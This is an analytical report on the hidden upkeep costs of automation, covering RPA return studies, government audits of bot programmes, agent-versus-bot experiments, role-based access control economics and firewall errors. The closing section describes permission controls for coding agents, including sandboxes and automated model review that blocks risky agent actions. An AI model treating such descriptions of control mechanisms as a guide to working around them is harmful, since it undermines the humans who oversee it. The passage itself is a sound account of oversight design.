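Most of the return comes from $50.3 million of extra profit that Forrester attributes to business growth. In the third year, nearly two-thirds of the extra revenue depends on existing customers spending 5% more. Forrester lists the source of that 5% as "Composite", meaning the imaginary company in its study.

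The result is much better when measured in hours. In the third year the composite company saves about 497,000 hours, while a team of 31 works about 62,000. Automation can therefore save much more labour than it requires and still not pay for itself through labour savings alone, because the company also has to buy software and other services.

Forrester's *Unleashing Time And Cost Savings With Microsoft Power Automate RPA* summarises a similar study, which found a 248% return on Microsoft's whole automation product. It gives no figure for upkeep labour, but it shows that companies retire bots for reasons other than breakage. Dropping older automation tools accounts for $9.5 million of the benefits, and one customer had almost finished moving its bots to Microsoft's software for financial reasons.

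### Where the failure figures come from

The claim that 30% to 50% of RPA projects fail appears to come from a brochure, EY's *Get ready for robots* (2016). EY, a consultancy that installs bots for financial companies, wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". It didn't describe a sample or define failure. Companies often called EY in after a first attempt had gone wrong, so it probably saw more failures than most. The figure also covers only first projects, and some of these clients presumably succeeded on the second try. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) later attributed the figure to "an EY study".

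Another popular statistic is that only 3% of organisations use RPA on a large scale. It comes from Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, which reports an online survey of organisations from September 2017. Asked "Are you familiar with RPA?", 3% of 424 respondents, or about 13, answered that their organisation was already scaling it, with 50 or more robots. But 47% had not started using RPA, and about 6% of those that had were scaling it. In Deloitte's next survey, *The robots are waiting*, 4% of all respondents had more than 50 robots.

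The number of robots is also a poor measure of success. Xchanging, with 27 robots, would not count as large-scale in Deloitte's survey. Deloitte also describes a bank where about 150 robots did the work of at least 400 people, and a competitor that needed around 500 robots for the same work because it had planned less well. The survey would treat both banks as successes, although the second has more than three times as many robots to maintain.

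Three surveys asked companies how often their bots break. The software vendors Pega and Tricentis announced theirs in *Survey* (2019) and *RPA Reality Check*. Tricentis hired Forrester to run its survey, and QA Financial's *Software test automation key to firms success in scaling RPA* describes the sample. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* reports on a 2022 survey for the vendor Robocorp.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
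|---|---|---|---|
| Pega | 509 decision-makers at companies that use bots | 87% have some bot failures | Bots and broader process automation |
| Tricentis | 271 US decision-makers at companies that use bots | 45% deal with broken bots at least weekly | Software testing and low-maintenance bots |
| Robocorp | Number not given | 69% have broken bots at least weekly | A competing type of RPA |

None of these reports gives the exact wording of its questions, and all three sponsors could use the results to sell an alternative. Pega later cited its 87% figure when it launched self-repairing bots, according to Digitalisation World's *Self-healing RPA*. Yet the 87% includes 44% who said the amount of breakage was small. Two-thirds of Pega's respondents also said bots had brought more value than they expected.

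How much it matters that bots break "at least weekly" depends on how many bots a company has. insideHPC's *The State of Automation in 2022* (2022) describes a survey in which 400 managers and analysts reported an average of 120 automated processes per company. If one of these processes breaks each week and takes eight hours to repair, repairs take 416 hours a year. QA Financial reports that a repair usually takes a day. If each process saves 1,000 hours, roughly the minimum that EY recommends, repairs use up about 0.3% of the gross saving. A company with only five such processes and the same weekly breakage would lose about 8%.

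If a bot broke every working day, the larger company would spend about 2,000 hours a year on repairs, still under 2% of its gross saving. But repairs are only part of upkeep. The surveys leave out the time spent testing working bots and changing them when the business changes. Staff also have to do a bot's work by hand while it is broken.

### Costs that vendors and consultants admit

A source with a financial stake in a product is more believable when it admits a cost that makes the product look worse. The vendor UiPath says in *Why RPA deployments fail* that many companies underestimate the work needed after launch. UiPath blames this on weak management by the customer, an explanation that serves its own interests. But EY also lists underestimating this work as a common mistake, and 41% of Pega's respondents said managing bots took more time and resources than they had expected.

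The sources also admit that bots are harder to build than advertisements suggest. EY says that business staff can automate a simple process after a day or two of training, but need at least two weeks of classes and two to three months of supervised work to build reliable bots. In the Tricentis survey, 79% of companies said their bots required advanced programming skills. Among the 32 respondents to Deloitte's questions about results, 63% had expected to get their bots running sooner, and 37% had expected it to cost less.

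Exceptions account for some of the extra work. EY recommends automating about 70% of a process and leaving the rest to people, because handling the remaining 30% can double the time it takes to build the bot. O2 did not automate a process at all if doing so would save the work of fewer than three employees, while EY would accept a saving of half of one employee's work. A company that follows O2's rule will report higher returns per bot because it doesn't build bots that save only a little.

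The hours that bots save may not save the company money. EY warns that unless managers reorganise the work, staff "drift off" to other tasks, such as giving customers better service. These tasks may be worthwhile, but the company still pays the same wages. Forrester allows for this in its study for SS&C Blue Prism by counting only half of the saved hours as productive. That assumption removes about 248,000 hours in the third year, four times as many as the whole automation team works.

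Tricentis reports that most companies in its survey did not know the total scale and cost of their RPA programmes. Managers at such companies may know that bots have taken over a tedious job, but they can't calculate a return.

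## Robotic process automation: audits and measured projects

Companies seldom let outsiders check how many hours their bots save. US government agencies have less choice because their inspectors general can demand records and interview staff. Inspectors general at two agencies have checked official claims about bots, and neither claim held up.

### The General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs office buildings and purchasing for the federal government, stated in its financial report for 2020 that over 70 bots saved it more than 240,000 working hours a year. That is about 3,400 hours per bot, well above the roughly 2,000 that a full-time employee works. The programme's manager gave the same average in an interview for *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption* (GovernmentCIO Media & Research), and said there were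 no "bad projects".

GSA's Office of Inspector General (GSA OIG) published an audit of the claim in November 2023. The auditors found that GSA was not confirming with the bots' users how many hours the bots had saved, and called the 240,000-hour figure inaccurate and unreliable.

The true saving is therefore unknown. The programme's manager said employees spent the time they gained on customer service, so even real time savings may not have reduced GSA's spending.

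GSA did not track what its bots cost, so nobody could tell how many of the hours saved were offset by upkeep. The savings were unproven, but the audit does not show that configuration or upkeep work cancelled them out.

The auditors recommended that GSA measure the hours saved in a way that others could check, and track the cost of developing each bot. In June 2026, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the agency had taken appropriate action and that no further action was needed. The reviewers examined documents and did "limited testing" of the new procedures, but did not publish a new estimate of the hours saved. GSA OIG had also audited the programme's security in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024).

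### The Department of Housing and Urban Development

HUD OIG's *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) covers a much smaller programme, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), but gives the cost of some bots. HUD reported that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours a year. The inspectors asked the offices that were supposed to be using them and found seven distinct bots in use, saving about 1,015 hours, or 7% of the claim.

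| Bots | Hours claimed | Hours saved | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on open financial obligations | 9,100 | 0 | Took three years to build, by which time staff had done the work by hand |
| Survey emails to grant recipients | 2,100 | 0 | Not yet in use, and expected to save only 24 hours after HUD reduced its functions |
| Three bots for internal billing | 1,500 | 501 | HUD had counted the estimate for all three bots three times |
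| Reassigning staff roles in an IT system | 316 | 316 | In use |
| Eight others | 628 | 198 | Three not in use |

Two-thirds of the claimed saving at HUD came from one bot that nobody had used. HUD's IT office relied on other offices' initial estimates and did not measure the results. Its software could have kept a central log of every bot's activity, but it wasn't storing one, and neither the officials nor the contractor knew that.

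HUD paid a contractor at least $408,238 to build the bot that reassigns staff roles. HUD OIG calculates that each hour saved will cost about $250 if the department uses the bot for five years. The bot worked as planned, but if the money paid for labour at less than $250 an hour, as it probably did, the contractor spent more hours writing the bot's rules than the bot will save in those five years, even before any upkeep.

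Another bot, meant to remind employees who had not completed their security training, cost at least $489,885 and was still not in use after more than 18 months of development. It would have saved 100 hours a year. The inspectors thought HUD could have done the job with its ordinary spreadsheet and email programs. By their figures, none of the 14 bots would have saved enough time to meet EY's minimum of about 1,000 hours a year.

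HUD also had only two employees managing its RPA programme, and they had other duties and little RPA training. The main contract, which cost about $1.2 million in its first year, ended in March 2022. After that, HUD's staff could not properly maintain the bots if they stopped working or needed changes. Low upkeep hours at such an agency would therefore be weak evidence that the bots needed little upkeep.

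The inspectors' figures are imprecise. The hours come from what users told them, since there were no logs to check. The costs leave out HUD's own staff and any other contractors, which makes the bots look cheaper than they were.

### Two organisations that counted upkeep

Neither inspector general could measure upkeep. *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) gives rough figures for two cases, based on interviews with the managers involved.

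The first organisation is a large company that sells to other businesses. It used to need 20 full-time employees to process invoices under its customer contracts, but needed only five after introducing a bot. Two employees also monitored the bot full time, fixing faults, adding new invoice formats and inspecting the results. If these two were in addition to the five, upkeep took two of the 15 positions saved (13%), leaving a net saving of 13 positions.

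Setting up the bot took more than 12 months. Three employees worked on connecting it to existing systems, and the company paid the vendor $150,000 and outside consultants $100,000. If the three worked on nothing else for a year, they spent 6,000 hours. The $250,000 would have bought another 5,000 hours of clerical work at $50 an hour, for a total of 11,000 hours. A saving of 13 positions is about 26,000 hours a year, so the company would have recovered those hours in about five months. The actual time was somewhat longer, because the bot was only 60% accurate at first and took six months to reach 95%.

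Configuring the bots for the first project took far less labour than they saved, but the company found it so painful that it decided not to use bots for anything else. It also thought that only about half of the other tasks it wanted to automate were feasible.

The second organisation, a hospital, spent about 18 months on a bot for two billing tasks that involved only one insurer and one department. The bot saved about a fifth of one employee's time, or 400 hours a year. Quarterly updates to the hospital's record system and frequent changes to insurers' websites broke it, and the hospital eventually had to build a special connection to make it more reliable. The hospital paid the vendor to look after the bot, but its own managers still reviewed the results. Eight hours of review a week would alone cancel the saving, so the bot may well have taken more labour than it replaced.

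Wornow and colleagues were proposing an AI system to replace such bots, so they had a reason to pick unhappy customers when they chose these two cases from a larger set of interviews. The figures are also round estimates from memory. Still, the difference between the cases fits the earlier arithmetic about volume. Two full-time monitors are a small share of the labor saved when a bot does the work of 15 people, but even a few hours of upkeep a week are a large share when it does a fifth of one person's work.

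### Bots and AI agents on the same task

AI agents can do this kind of screen work without a script. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a scripted bot with an agent on a task that a Brazilian breast specialist had been doing by hand. Each system logged in to a laboratory's website, searched for each patient, and downloaded mammogram and ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025. It had to skip duplicates and some similarly named letters about planned operations. Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

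| | Scripted bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Wanted reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The bot did better on every measure. The time per patient matters least, since nobody has to wait. The bot saves about 16 cents a report in computing costs, which don't include human work. At that rate, it has to fetch roughly 320 reports to pay for one extra hour of a programmer's time at $50.

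The agent made 11 more mistakes than the bot, and these could easily cost more than the extra computing. If each takes ten minutes to find and correct, they add about 46 seconds of work per report, or 65 cents at the same hourly rate, which is four times the difference in computing cost. The gap may be smaller with current models, because the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model well behind them.

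The experiment barely tests upkeep, because the website's layout did not change during the study and a week is too short to expect much change. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly test whether the agent adapts better. They also did not report how long either system took to build or repair.

Their description shows, though, that the agent needed configuration too. The developers wrote instructions telling it not to return to the login page, repeat a search, or extract reports by its own methods. They used ordinary code to filter the exams, save the files and detect duplicates. The bot sometimes read the wrong part of a page, and the developers had to search its logs to find out why.

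Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, measured how long it took to build UiPath bots and to write instructions for an Anthropic agent, using practice tasks from an RPA training site. For a task that involved watching a share price, the bot took about 38 minutes to build and the agent's instructions took 10. For copying details from four invoices, the bot took about 240 minutes and the instructions took 15. The bots succeeded in all ten runs of each task, while the agent succeeded in nine runs of the first and six of the second.

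If a person needs ten minutes to redo a failed invoice run, the agent's four failures in ten runs add an average of four minutes of labour per run, and the bot makes up for its extra 225 minutes of building time after about 56 runs. If the agent failed only once in 100 runs, the bot would need 2,250 runs. The agent in this test used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, so its failure rate is a poor guide to current agents. The building times are also uncertain, because one developer built each bot once. The four hours for the invoice bot included about an hour of reading documentation and another correcting a mistake.

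A third task came closer to testing upkeep, because it used a web form whose fields changed position in every round. The agent found the right fields, but its software froze before it could finish. The bot completed all ten runs, but its developer knew the fields would move and could prepare for it. An office bot is more likely to break because of a change nobody warned its developer about.

### When the screen changes

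The hospital's bot had trouble with quarterly updates and with changes to insurers' websites. *Agentic Compilation* (2026), by contrast, treats the cost of rebuilding scripts as negligible. It argues that websites undergo major redesigns only once or twice a year and that smaller changes rarely affect the parts of a page a script depends on, but it gives no measurements.

*WebTestPilot* (2026) measured whether individual steps in an automated test still work after a website's interface changes. WebTestPilot is an AI tool that tests websites by clicking through them, so it has to find buttons and boxes just as a bot does. Its developers compared it with three conventional ways of writing test scripts, using two real interface changes, at Amazon and the US Postal Service, and three artificial ones. After the changes, the AI tool still found the right element for 39 of 40 actions, compared with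 33, 32 and 29 for the conventional scripts.

These differences grow with the length of the task. If each step independently had a 33 in 40 chance of still working, a ten-step script would keep working about 15% of the time. At 39 in 40, it would keep working about 78% of the time. Real breakages tend to cluster, because a redesign often changes several elements on the same page, so more scripts would keep working than these figures suggest. The sample of forty actions is also small, and the experiment measured the number of broken steps but not the time needed to fix them.

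Some software tries to repair a broken step automatically. In *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026), a testing program stores the address of each element on a web page. For a demonstration, its developer replaced one stored address with a false one, and the program found a correct address in less than a second. This was an easy test because there was only one error and the page had not changed. The paper still allows four to eight hours a month for an engineer to maintain the tests. Someone has to decide what the tests should do when the website works differently.

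Changes to a website's design can also cause problems for AI agents. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate different periods of web design. The 231 goals were the same in every version. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. Agents that read the page's text became brittle after extra training on a single version.

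Training on several versions raised the success rate of one small open model from 20.4% to 37.7%, and that of another from 0.7% to 27.0%. People had to correct a written plan for each training task, but only for one version of the site, and a stronger AI model then worked out the clicks for the others. This reduces the human work per version but does not eliminate it. Much stronger agents might cope with a redesign without extra training.

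None of these experiments compared the time a person needs to repair a bot after a change with the time needed to correct an agent. It is reasonable to expect agents to need fewer repairs than bots, but the experiments do not show how many hours that would save.

### Agents that write the scripts

A company can combine agents and scripts by having an agent do a task a few times and then turn what it did into a script. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), the resulting scripts solved all 30 test cases, and the agent solved 29. A script typically took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 seconds for the agent, and called the language model once instead of about ten times.

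In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how many times someone must use such a script before it saves as many tokens as were used to make it. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for language models. The tasks included adding calendar entries, deleting notes and filling in a spreadsheet. Eleven of 20 attempts produced a working script. These scripts reached that point after about 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 counting the tokens from the agent's original runs.

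Each working script used 94% to 99.9% fewer tokens per task than the agent, but the overall saving was much smaller. In simulations based on the order in which real tasks had arrived, a system that decided when to write a script reduced total token use by 17.3% on average, compared with using the agent every time. Failed attempts also used tokens, and some tasks did not recur often enough for a script to save as many tokens as it took to write. Earlier automation showed a similar gap between gross and net savings, although here a machine writes the scripts.

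Ming and colleagues included changes to the screen in their model but did not measure how often they happen. If a script is equally likely to have been broken by a change at each use, the average number of uses it lasts is one divided by that probability. With two such changes a year, a script that runs every working day would last about 130 uses, far more than any of the eleven needed. A script that runs once a month would last six, too few for several of them.

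These token counts do not include human work. To find out whether a script worked, the researchers needed a way to reset each task and an automatic check of the result, both of which were available for the test tasks. In an office, somebody would have to write the check, and they would need to know which results were correct, including in unusual cases.

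## Access rules for staff and software bots: economic studies and audits

Organisations have decades of experience in writing access rules for employees, networks and bots.

### Why nobody notices excess access

If a payroll bot has a wrong rule, an employee gets the wrong pay and complains. An access rule that is too narrow is also noticed quickly, because the clerk who can't open a file phones the help desk. But if a payroll clerk needs the salary records of one department and can open those of the whole company, the work gets done as usual and the administrator gets no complaints, just as if the access were exactly right.

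Administrators therefore hear complaints only about access that is too narrow. Each complaint takes time to handle, and the quickest way to prevent the next one is to grant more access than the current request needs. Users of AI agents have the same incentive when they write allow-rules.

Excess access also builds up when people change jobs, because they ask for the access they now need but hardly anyone asks an administrator to remove the old access. O'Connor and Loomis (2010), in *2010 Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, call this permission drift. Their example is a trader at the French bank Société Générale who had kept permissions from an earlier back-office job and used them to create fictitious trades. The bank lost €4.9 billion, or about $7.2 billion.

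Granting too little access also carries some risk. Employees who lack the access they need for their jobs may borrow a colleague's account, and then the records show the wrong person opening a file.

Rules for doing a task can also fail without anyone complaining. Brigham and Women's Hospital discovered the missing lead-test alerts by plotting daily counts. An administrator can similarly list the permissions that nobody has used for six months, but the list doesn't show which are unnecessary and which the accounts department will need at year-end.

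### How role-based access control works

Without roles, administrators usually keep an *access control list* for each file, database or program, naming the people who may use it. Suppose a bank has 200 tellers who each need the same 30 permissions. The lists will need 6,000 entries. With role-based access control, the bank creates a role called "teller", gives it the 30 permissions and assigns 200 people to it, which makes 230 entries. When the tellers get a new program, an administrator changes one role instead of 200 people's access. When a teller moves to the loans department, the administrator removes that person from the role instead of searching the lists for 30 entries.

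Setting this up begins with an inventory of the existing permissions. Somebody has to label each one in words that business managers understand, since a permission may appear in the system only as the code name of a mainframe transaction. O'Connor and Loomis call this step alone "permission engineering".

The organisation then has to find its roles. It can ask experienced staff which steps a task involves and have IT staff look up the permissions for each step, but this takes a lot of labour. It can also use role mining, in which software looks for groups of people who already have similar access. This is faster, but it copies past mistakes. If most tellers still have access to a system they stopped using years ago, the software may well include that access in the teller role. Software that writes an agent's permissions from a log of its past actions could have the same problem.

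Next, administrators assign permissions to roles and people to roles. They may also add constraints to keep one person from completing a sensitive task alone. For example, the system can block anyone from holding both the role that requests payments and the role that approves them. A looser constraint lets the same person hold both roles but not use both on the same purchase.

Exceptions are harder to handle with roles. Suppose some of the 200 tellers also exchange foreign currency, some handle business accounts and some can open the vault. If the bank creates a role for each possible combination of these duties, including none, it has eight teller roles instead of one. With ten optional duties, it would have 1,024. The bank could instead create a small role for each duty, so that three duties need only three extra roles, but then somebody has to check which combinations are dangerous. Or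 an administrator could give the permissions directly to individual tellers, which brings back the lists that roles were supposed to replace.

Two jobs with identical permissions may still need separate roles. O'Connor and Loomis give the example of a clerk and a loan officer. Giving both the same role would mean one fewer role, but it would confuse a manager who reviewed the access list and found clerks listed as loan officers.

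Finally, managers have to review the roles periodically, because a role can accumulate unnecessary permissions just as a person can, and an error in a role affects everyone who holds it. The review is still much shorter than with lists, since a manager can confirm that 200 people are tellers without reading 6,000 entries.

In practice, organisations mix the two methods. Many IT managers told O'Connor and Loomis that for some users and permissions, defining and maintaining roles would always cost too much. One organisation had created so many roles that maintaining them became an unexpected burden. In the early 2000s, some companies tried to use roles to manage access to all their systems at once, and the projects failed because they were too large.

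### A forecast based on one company's costs

The US standards institute NIST published the first formal model of role-based access control in 1992. It also commissioned the research organisation RTI to carry out two studies of the method's economic effects. Gallaher, O'Connor and Kropp forecast in *The Economic Impact of Role-Based Access Control* (2002) that it would bring US organisations a net benefit of $671 million by 2006, after discounting later years.

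The evidence for this forecast was thin. The researchers emailed 9,530 subscribers to a security magazine, and 92 companies answered at least part of the survey. They also interviewed eight software developers and studied one insurance company in detail. The estimated cost of introducing roles, $78.36 per employee, came entirely from the insurance company, which expected to spend about $784,000 on a system for 10,000 users.

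The insurer sold its policies through hundreds of independent local agencies. It expected the new system to save about $661,000 a year and recover its cost in 14 months. However, $471,000 of the annual saving would come from letting the agencies enter policies online, which would free 16,000 hours a year that the insurer's staff spent on data entry, post and phone calls. Roles made the online service cheaper to run and more secure, but the reduction in staff work came from the service itself.

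Another $161,000 came from having each agency manage its own employees' access, which shifted the work to the agencies rather than eliminating it. Gallaher and colleagues argue that the agencies may still gain, because a new agent no longer has to wait for the insurer to set up an account. The remaining $29,000 came from simpler management of access for the insurer's own staff.

The insurer's $784,000 project cost covered the online service as well as access management. Savings on managing access, about $190,000 a year, would take about four years to recover that full amount, so counting only those savings makes the estimate too pessimistic. Defining the roles was a small part of the project, costing $14,548, or about 280 hours at the study's rate for systems administrators. The company was still introducing the system, and all the savings were predictions.

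### What roles cost and saved by 2010

O'Connor and Loomis had better data for their follow-up study. More than 150 organisations gave enough information for the economic analysis. Participating companies employed 2 million people, or 4.5% of everyone working for US organisations with more than 500 employees. O'Connor and Loomis asked managers to estimate how long access control took with and without roles.

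This table converts their averages into totals for a financial company with 10,000 employees:

| | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time cost** | | |
| Designing and introducing roles | 20,900 | $2,016,500 |
| Software and outside services | – | $393,600 |
| **Yearly savings** | | |
| Maintaining and reviewing access rules | 11,700 | $1,107,400 |
| New staff waiting for access | 5,500 | $298,000 |
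| Granting, changing and removing access | 350 | $23,800 |

The company would save about 17,550 hours a year, so it would recover the 20,900 hours of set-up in around 14 months. Recovering the financial costs, including software and annual fees, would take about 20 months. Introducing roles took 18 months on average, so a company might wait about three years from the start of the project to break even. The savings would then continue for as long as the roles stay useful.

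Business managers did almost two-thirds of the set-up work, presumably because IT staff can't decide alone what access a loan officer needs. Anyone who budgets for permission engineering as a purely technical job may therefore underestimate the work involved.

The saving on waiting time depends on how much new employees can do without full access. They got full access 6.6 hours sooner on average, and managers estimated that people were 58% as productive as normal while they waited. The 2002 study assumed 85%. Using 85% instead of 58% reduces the yearly saving on waiting from 5,500 hours to about 2,000, and the company then needs about 18 months to recover its set-up hours.

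Most of the savings are in reviewing and maintaining the rules, to which the 2002 forecast assigned no dollar value. The forecast was otherwise much too optimistic. In 2009 dollars, it put the cost of introducing roles at about $97 per employee, but the actual average was $241. It put yearly savings on administration and waiting at about $54 per employee, but O'Connor and Loomis found only $25 for 2006. With those savings alone, recovering the cost would have taken over nine years. Savings on maintenance and review added another $90 a year and reduced this to about two years.

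Companies had more reviewing to do partly because of new laws. The US passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Gallaher and colleagues had published their forecast. The Act requires public companies to report on the controls that keep their financial data accurate, so managers had to show who had access to which systems. Roles made this work cheaper, but a company under less regulation might have gained less from them.

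The savings also differ from those of an expert system or a bot. A bot replaces a clerk's work, whereas roles replace a more laborious way of controlling access. Comparing the two ways of controlling access shows that good configuration can cost much less than bad configuration, but not that access rules save labour compared with having no rules.

Even with roles, access rules need a lot of upkeep. Managers estimated that maintaining and reviewing access took 3.91 hours per employee per year with lists and 2.74 with roles, a 30% reduction. For 10,000 employees, the work would still take 27,400 hours a year with roles, or nearly 14 full-time jobs.

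O'Connor and Loomis estimate a net national benefit of about $6.1 billion between 1994 and 2009, after $5 billion in costs. The evidence that there was a net benefit is stronger than the evidence for this total. The researchers found participants through conferences, social media and professional associations, so managers interested in roles were probably more likely to respond, and organisations that had abandoned their projects may be missing. NIST also had an interest in the outcome, since the researchers credited it with $1.1 billion of the benefit in return for spending $2.6 million. Still, 84% of respondents who used roles said roles had made access rules more efficient to maintain, and actual costs would have to be several times the estimate to eliminate the gain over five years.

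Neither study put a value on better security. Companies didn't want to discuss their security failures with Gallaher and colleagues. The omitted value could be larger than everything the studies counted. Société Générale's loss of $7.2 billion exceeds the estimated net benefit of roles to all US organisations over 16 years, although old permissions were probably not the only cause of the loss.

### Errors in firewall rules

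A firewall is a device or program that controls which traffic may pass between networks, such as a company's network and the internet. A typical rule gives a source, a destination and a type of service, such as email, and allows or blocks matching traffic. Suppose a supplier needs to reach one server for a two-week test. Finding out which services the test uses might take an afternoon, so the administrator allows every service. When the test ends, nobody remembers to delete the rule.

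Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, counted errors in the firewall rules that companies actually used. For his 2004 paper, *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, he examined rule sets from 37 firewalls made by Check Point, according to Wang's presentation of the study. He looked for 12 mistakes that would allow more access than a typical company's security policy permits, according to the OpenNET Project's summary. Many of the rule sets violated well-established guidelines, and the more complex ones had more errors.

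Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with a larger sample that added firewalls from a second manufacturer, Cisco. Wool put the number of rule sets at more than 80 in a trade-site article, *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*. Among the most complex firewalls, 75% had at least 20 errors, according to a passage quoted in *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin. Of all the firewalls, 42% let Microsoft services in from outside, which left the networks open to worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves.

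More complex rule sets again had more errors. The larger study did not support the 2004 finding that firewalls with newer software seemed to have fewer errors. Upgrading the software may therefore not help much if the same people have to manage the same complex rules. Wool blamed human limits, writing in a 2006 mailing-list post that we "just can't wrap our heads around the complexity" of large firewall configurations.

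These samples are a poor guide to how common errors are. The 2004 rule sets came from organisations that had paid for an outside audit, perhaps because they already suspected problems. The later ones came from users of firewall-analysis software, which Wool's company, AlgoSec, sells, as flyingpenguin points out. Some of the errors may have been deliberate exceptions that an outsider could not recognise.

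The link between complexity and errors is more believable, because Wool compared firewalls within the same sample. But a larger rule set has more places for a mistake, so a higher error count may not mean each rule is more likely to be wrong. This may not matter much for security, since an attacker may need only one opening.

Wool advises keeping each rule set small. When a company adds a new part to its network, he recommends giving that part its own firewall instead of connecting it to the central one. A firewall that joins five networks has to control traffic between ten pairs of networks, and one that joins ten has to control 45 pairs. Separate firewalls mean more devices to maintain, but a change to one affects fewer connections. Ripple-down rules limited the effects of each change in much the same way.

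### Access for bots at the General Services Administration

A bot has its own account, and the people who build and run it can also access the bot and the systems it uses. At the end of 2022, the General Services Administration (GSA) had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. GSA's Office of Inspector General published its audit of the bots' security in August 2024.

GSA's own policy had required three types of monitoring:

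| Requirement | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous baseline monitoring | To warn managers if a bot read, changed or moved more data than it was allowed to | GSA never developed it |
| Weekly log reviews | To find errors in what each bot did | The staff who ran the bots never got access to the logs |
| Annual reviews | To decide whether each bot should keep running | Staff did not complete them |

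Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a new version of the policy without these three requirements.

The managers may have been right about the workload. If a weekly log review took 15 minutes per bot and an annual review took four hours, 119 bots would need about 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time employee. Those 17 hours per bot are easy to justify if the bot saves 500 hours a year, but they exceed the savings if it saves only ten. GSA could not make this comparison because it lacked reliable figures for the hours saved, as the earlier audit had found. But the workload can't be the whole explanation, since the staff could not have reviewed logs they had no permission to open.

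The auditors also looked at *system security plans*, which describe how each IT system is protected and what connects to it. They chose 20 active bots, which used 16 systems. None of the 16 plans had the updates about bots that GSA's policy required, and seven didn't mention bots at all. Ten didn't list and authorise the accounts that bots used. When GSA learned of this, it changed the required updates to "suggested actions". The auditors selected the bots by judgement rather than at random, so they do not apply the result to every system, but the sample covered 16 of the 21 GSA systems that interacted with bots.

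GSA also left access in place after it retired bots. The 24 retired bots had 56 custodians, the staff who run bots, and 55 of them kept their access for more than 14 days after the bot's retirement. Seven custodians of a bot that handled social security numbers and similar personal data kept theirs for almost ten months, and eight custodians of retired bots still had access when the auditors checked. GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers who had worked on these bots. The programme's director said nobody had considered how to retire bots when setting up the programme.

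Removing this access would not have taken long. In the NIST studies, an administrator needed 7.6 minutes to remove an employee's permissions with access control lists. At that rate, removing access for all 56 custodians and 13 developers would have taken less than nine hours. Even if each person had access to several systems, the job would have taken days rather than months. GSA seems to have neglected it because nothing prompted anyone to remove the access. A retired bot produces no output that could look wrong, and its former custodians had no reason to complain about access they no longer used. The audit doesn't report that anyone misused the access.

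GSA accepted all the recommendations but disagreed with parts of the finding. The auditors had warned that a bot could delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA replied that its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to do this by mistake, because bots can't delete or overwrite data unless someone has programmed them to. The auditors answered that they were describing the general risks of bots. GSA's argument doesn't cover deletions that someone programs incorrectly.

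GSA maintained that its revised policy kept the bots secure, but it agreed to require the updates to security plans again. The auditors objected that whenever they found staff weren't following a requirement, GSA had dropped it without first assessing whether it was needed.

GSA also argued that its policy only required someone to *notify* account managers within 14 days, and did not set a deadline for removing access. The auditors' description of the policy supports this reading, so the figure of 55 out of 56 may overstate how often staff broke the rule, but the lack of a deadline does not excuse a ten-month delay. GSA added that it disabled retired bots promptly, which reduced the risk. But the auditors found that people had also kept access to the systems and data behind the bots, which disabling a bot does not remove.

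## AI agent permissions: usage records and a controlled experiment

Administrators usually decide before work begins what an employee or a bot may open. Developers who use a coding agent make many such decisions while the agent works, often one command at a time. The companies that sell the agents can count these decisions, and some published their counts in 2026.

### Five ways to control a coding agent

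Suppose a developer asks an agent to update an old program. The agent edits some files, installs a newer library from the internet, runs the tests and uploads the result. The developer can control these actions in five ways, and can combine several of them.

| Setting | What happens when the agent tries to install the library | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | The agent waits until the developer allows or refuses | No stored rules, but an answer to every prompt |
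| Allow-rules | The installation goes ahead if a stored rule matches it | Rules for new types of command, and removal of old ones |
| Isolated environment | The installation fails unless someone has allowed a connection to that site | Configuration for each new tool, folder or site |
| No checks | The installation goes ahead | None |
| Automated review | A language model allows or blocks it | A list of places the company trusts, and any special rules |

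A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that lets the agent change certain files but cuts it off from the rest of the computer and usually from the internet. The agent can work freely there because it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, calls this safe but "high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. In the example, the developer would have to allow one connection for the library and perhaps another for the upload. Running the agent with no checks avoids this maintenance but provides no protection.

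Automated review is the newest option. Anthropic launched its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April. In Claude Code, harmless actions such as reading a file skip the review. For riskier ones, a language model checks the user's messages and the agent's commands and makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the case again with more reasoning before making a final decision. A blocked agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for permission.

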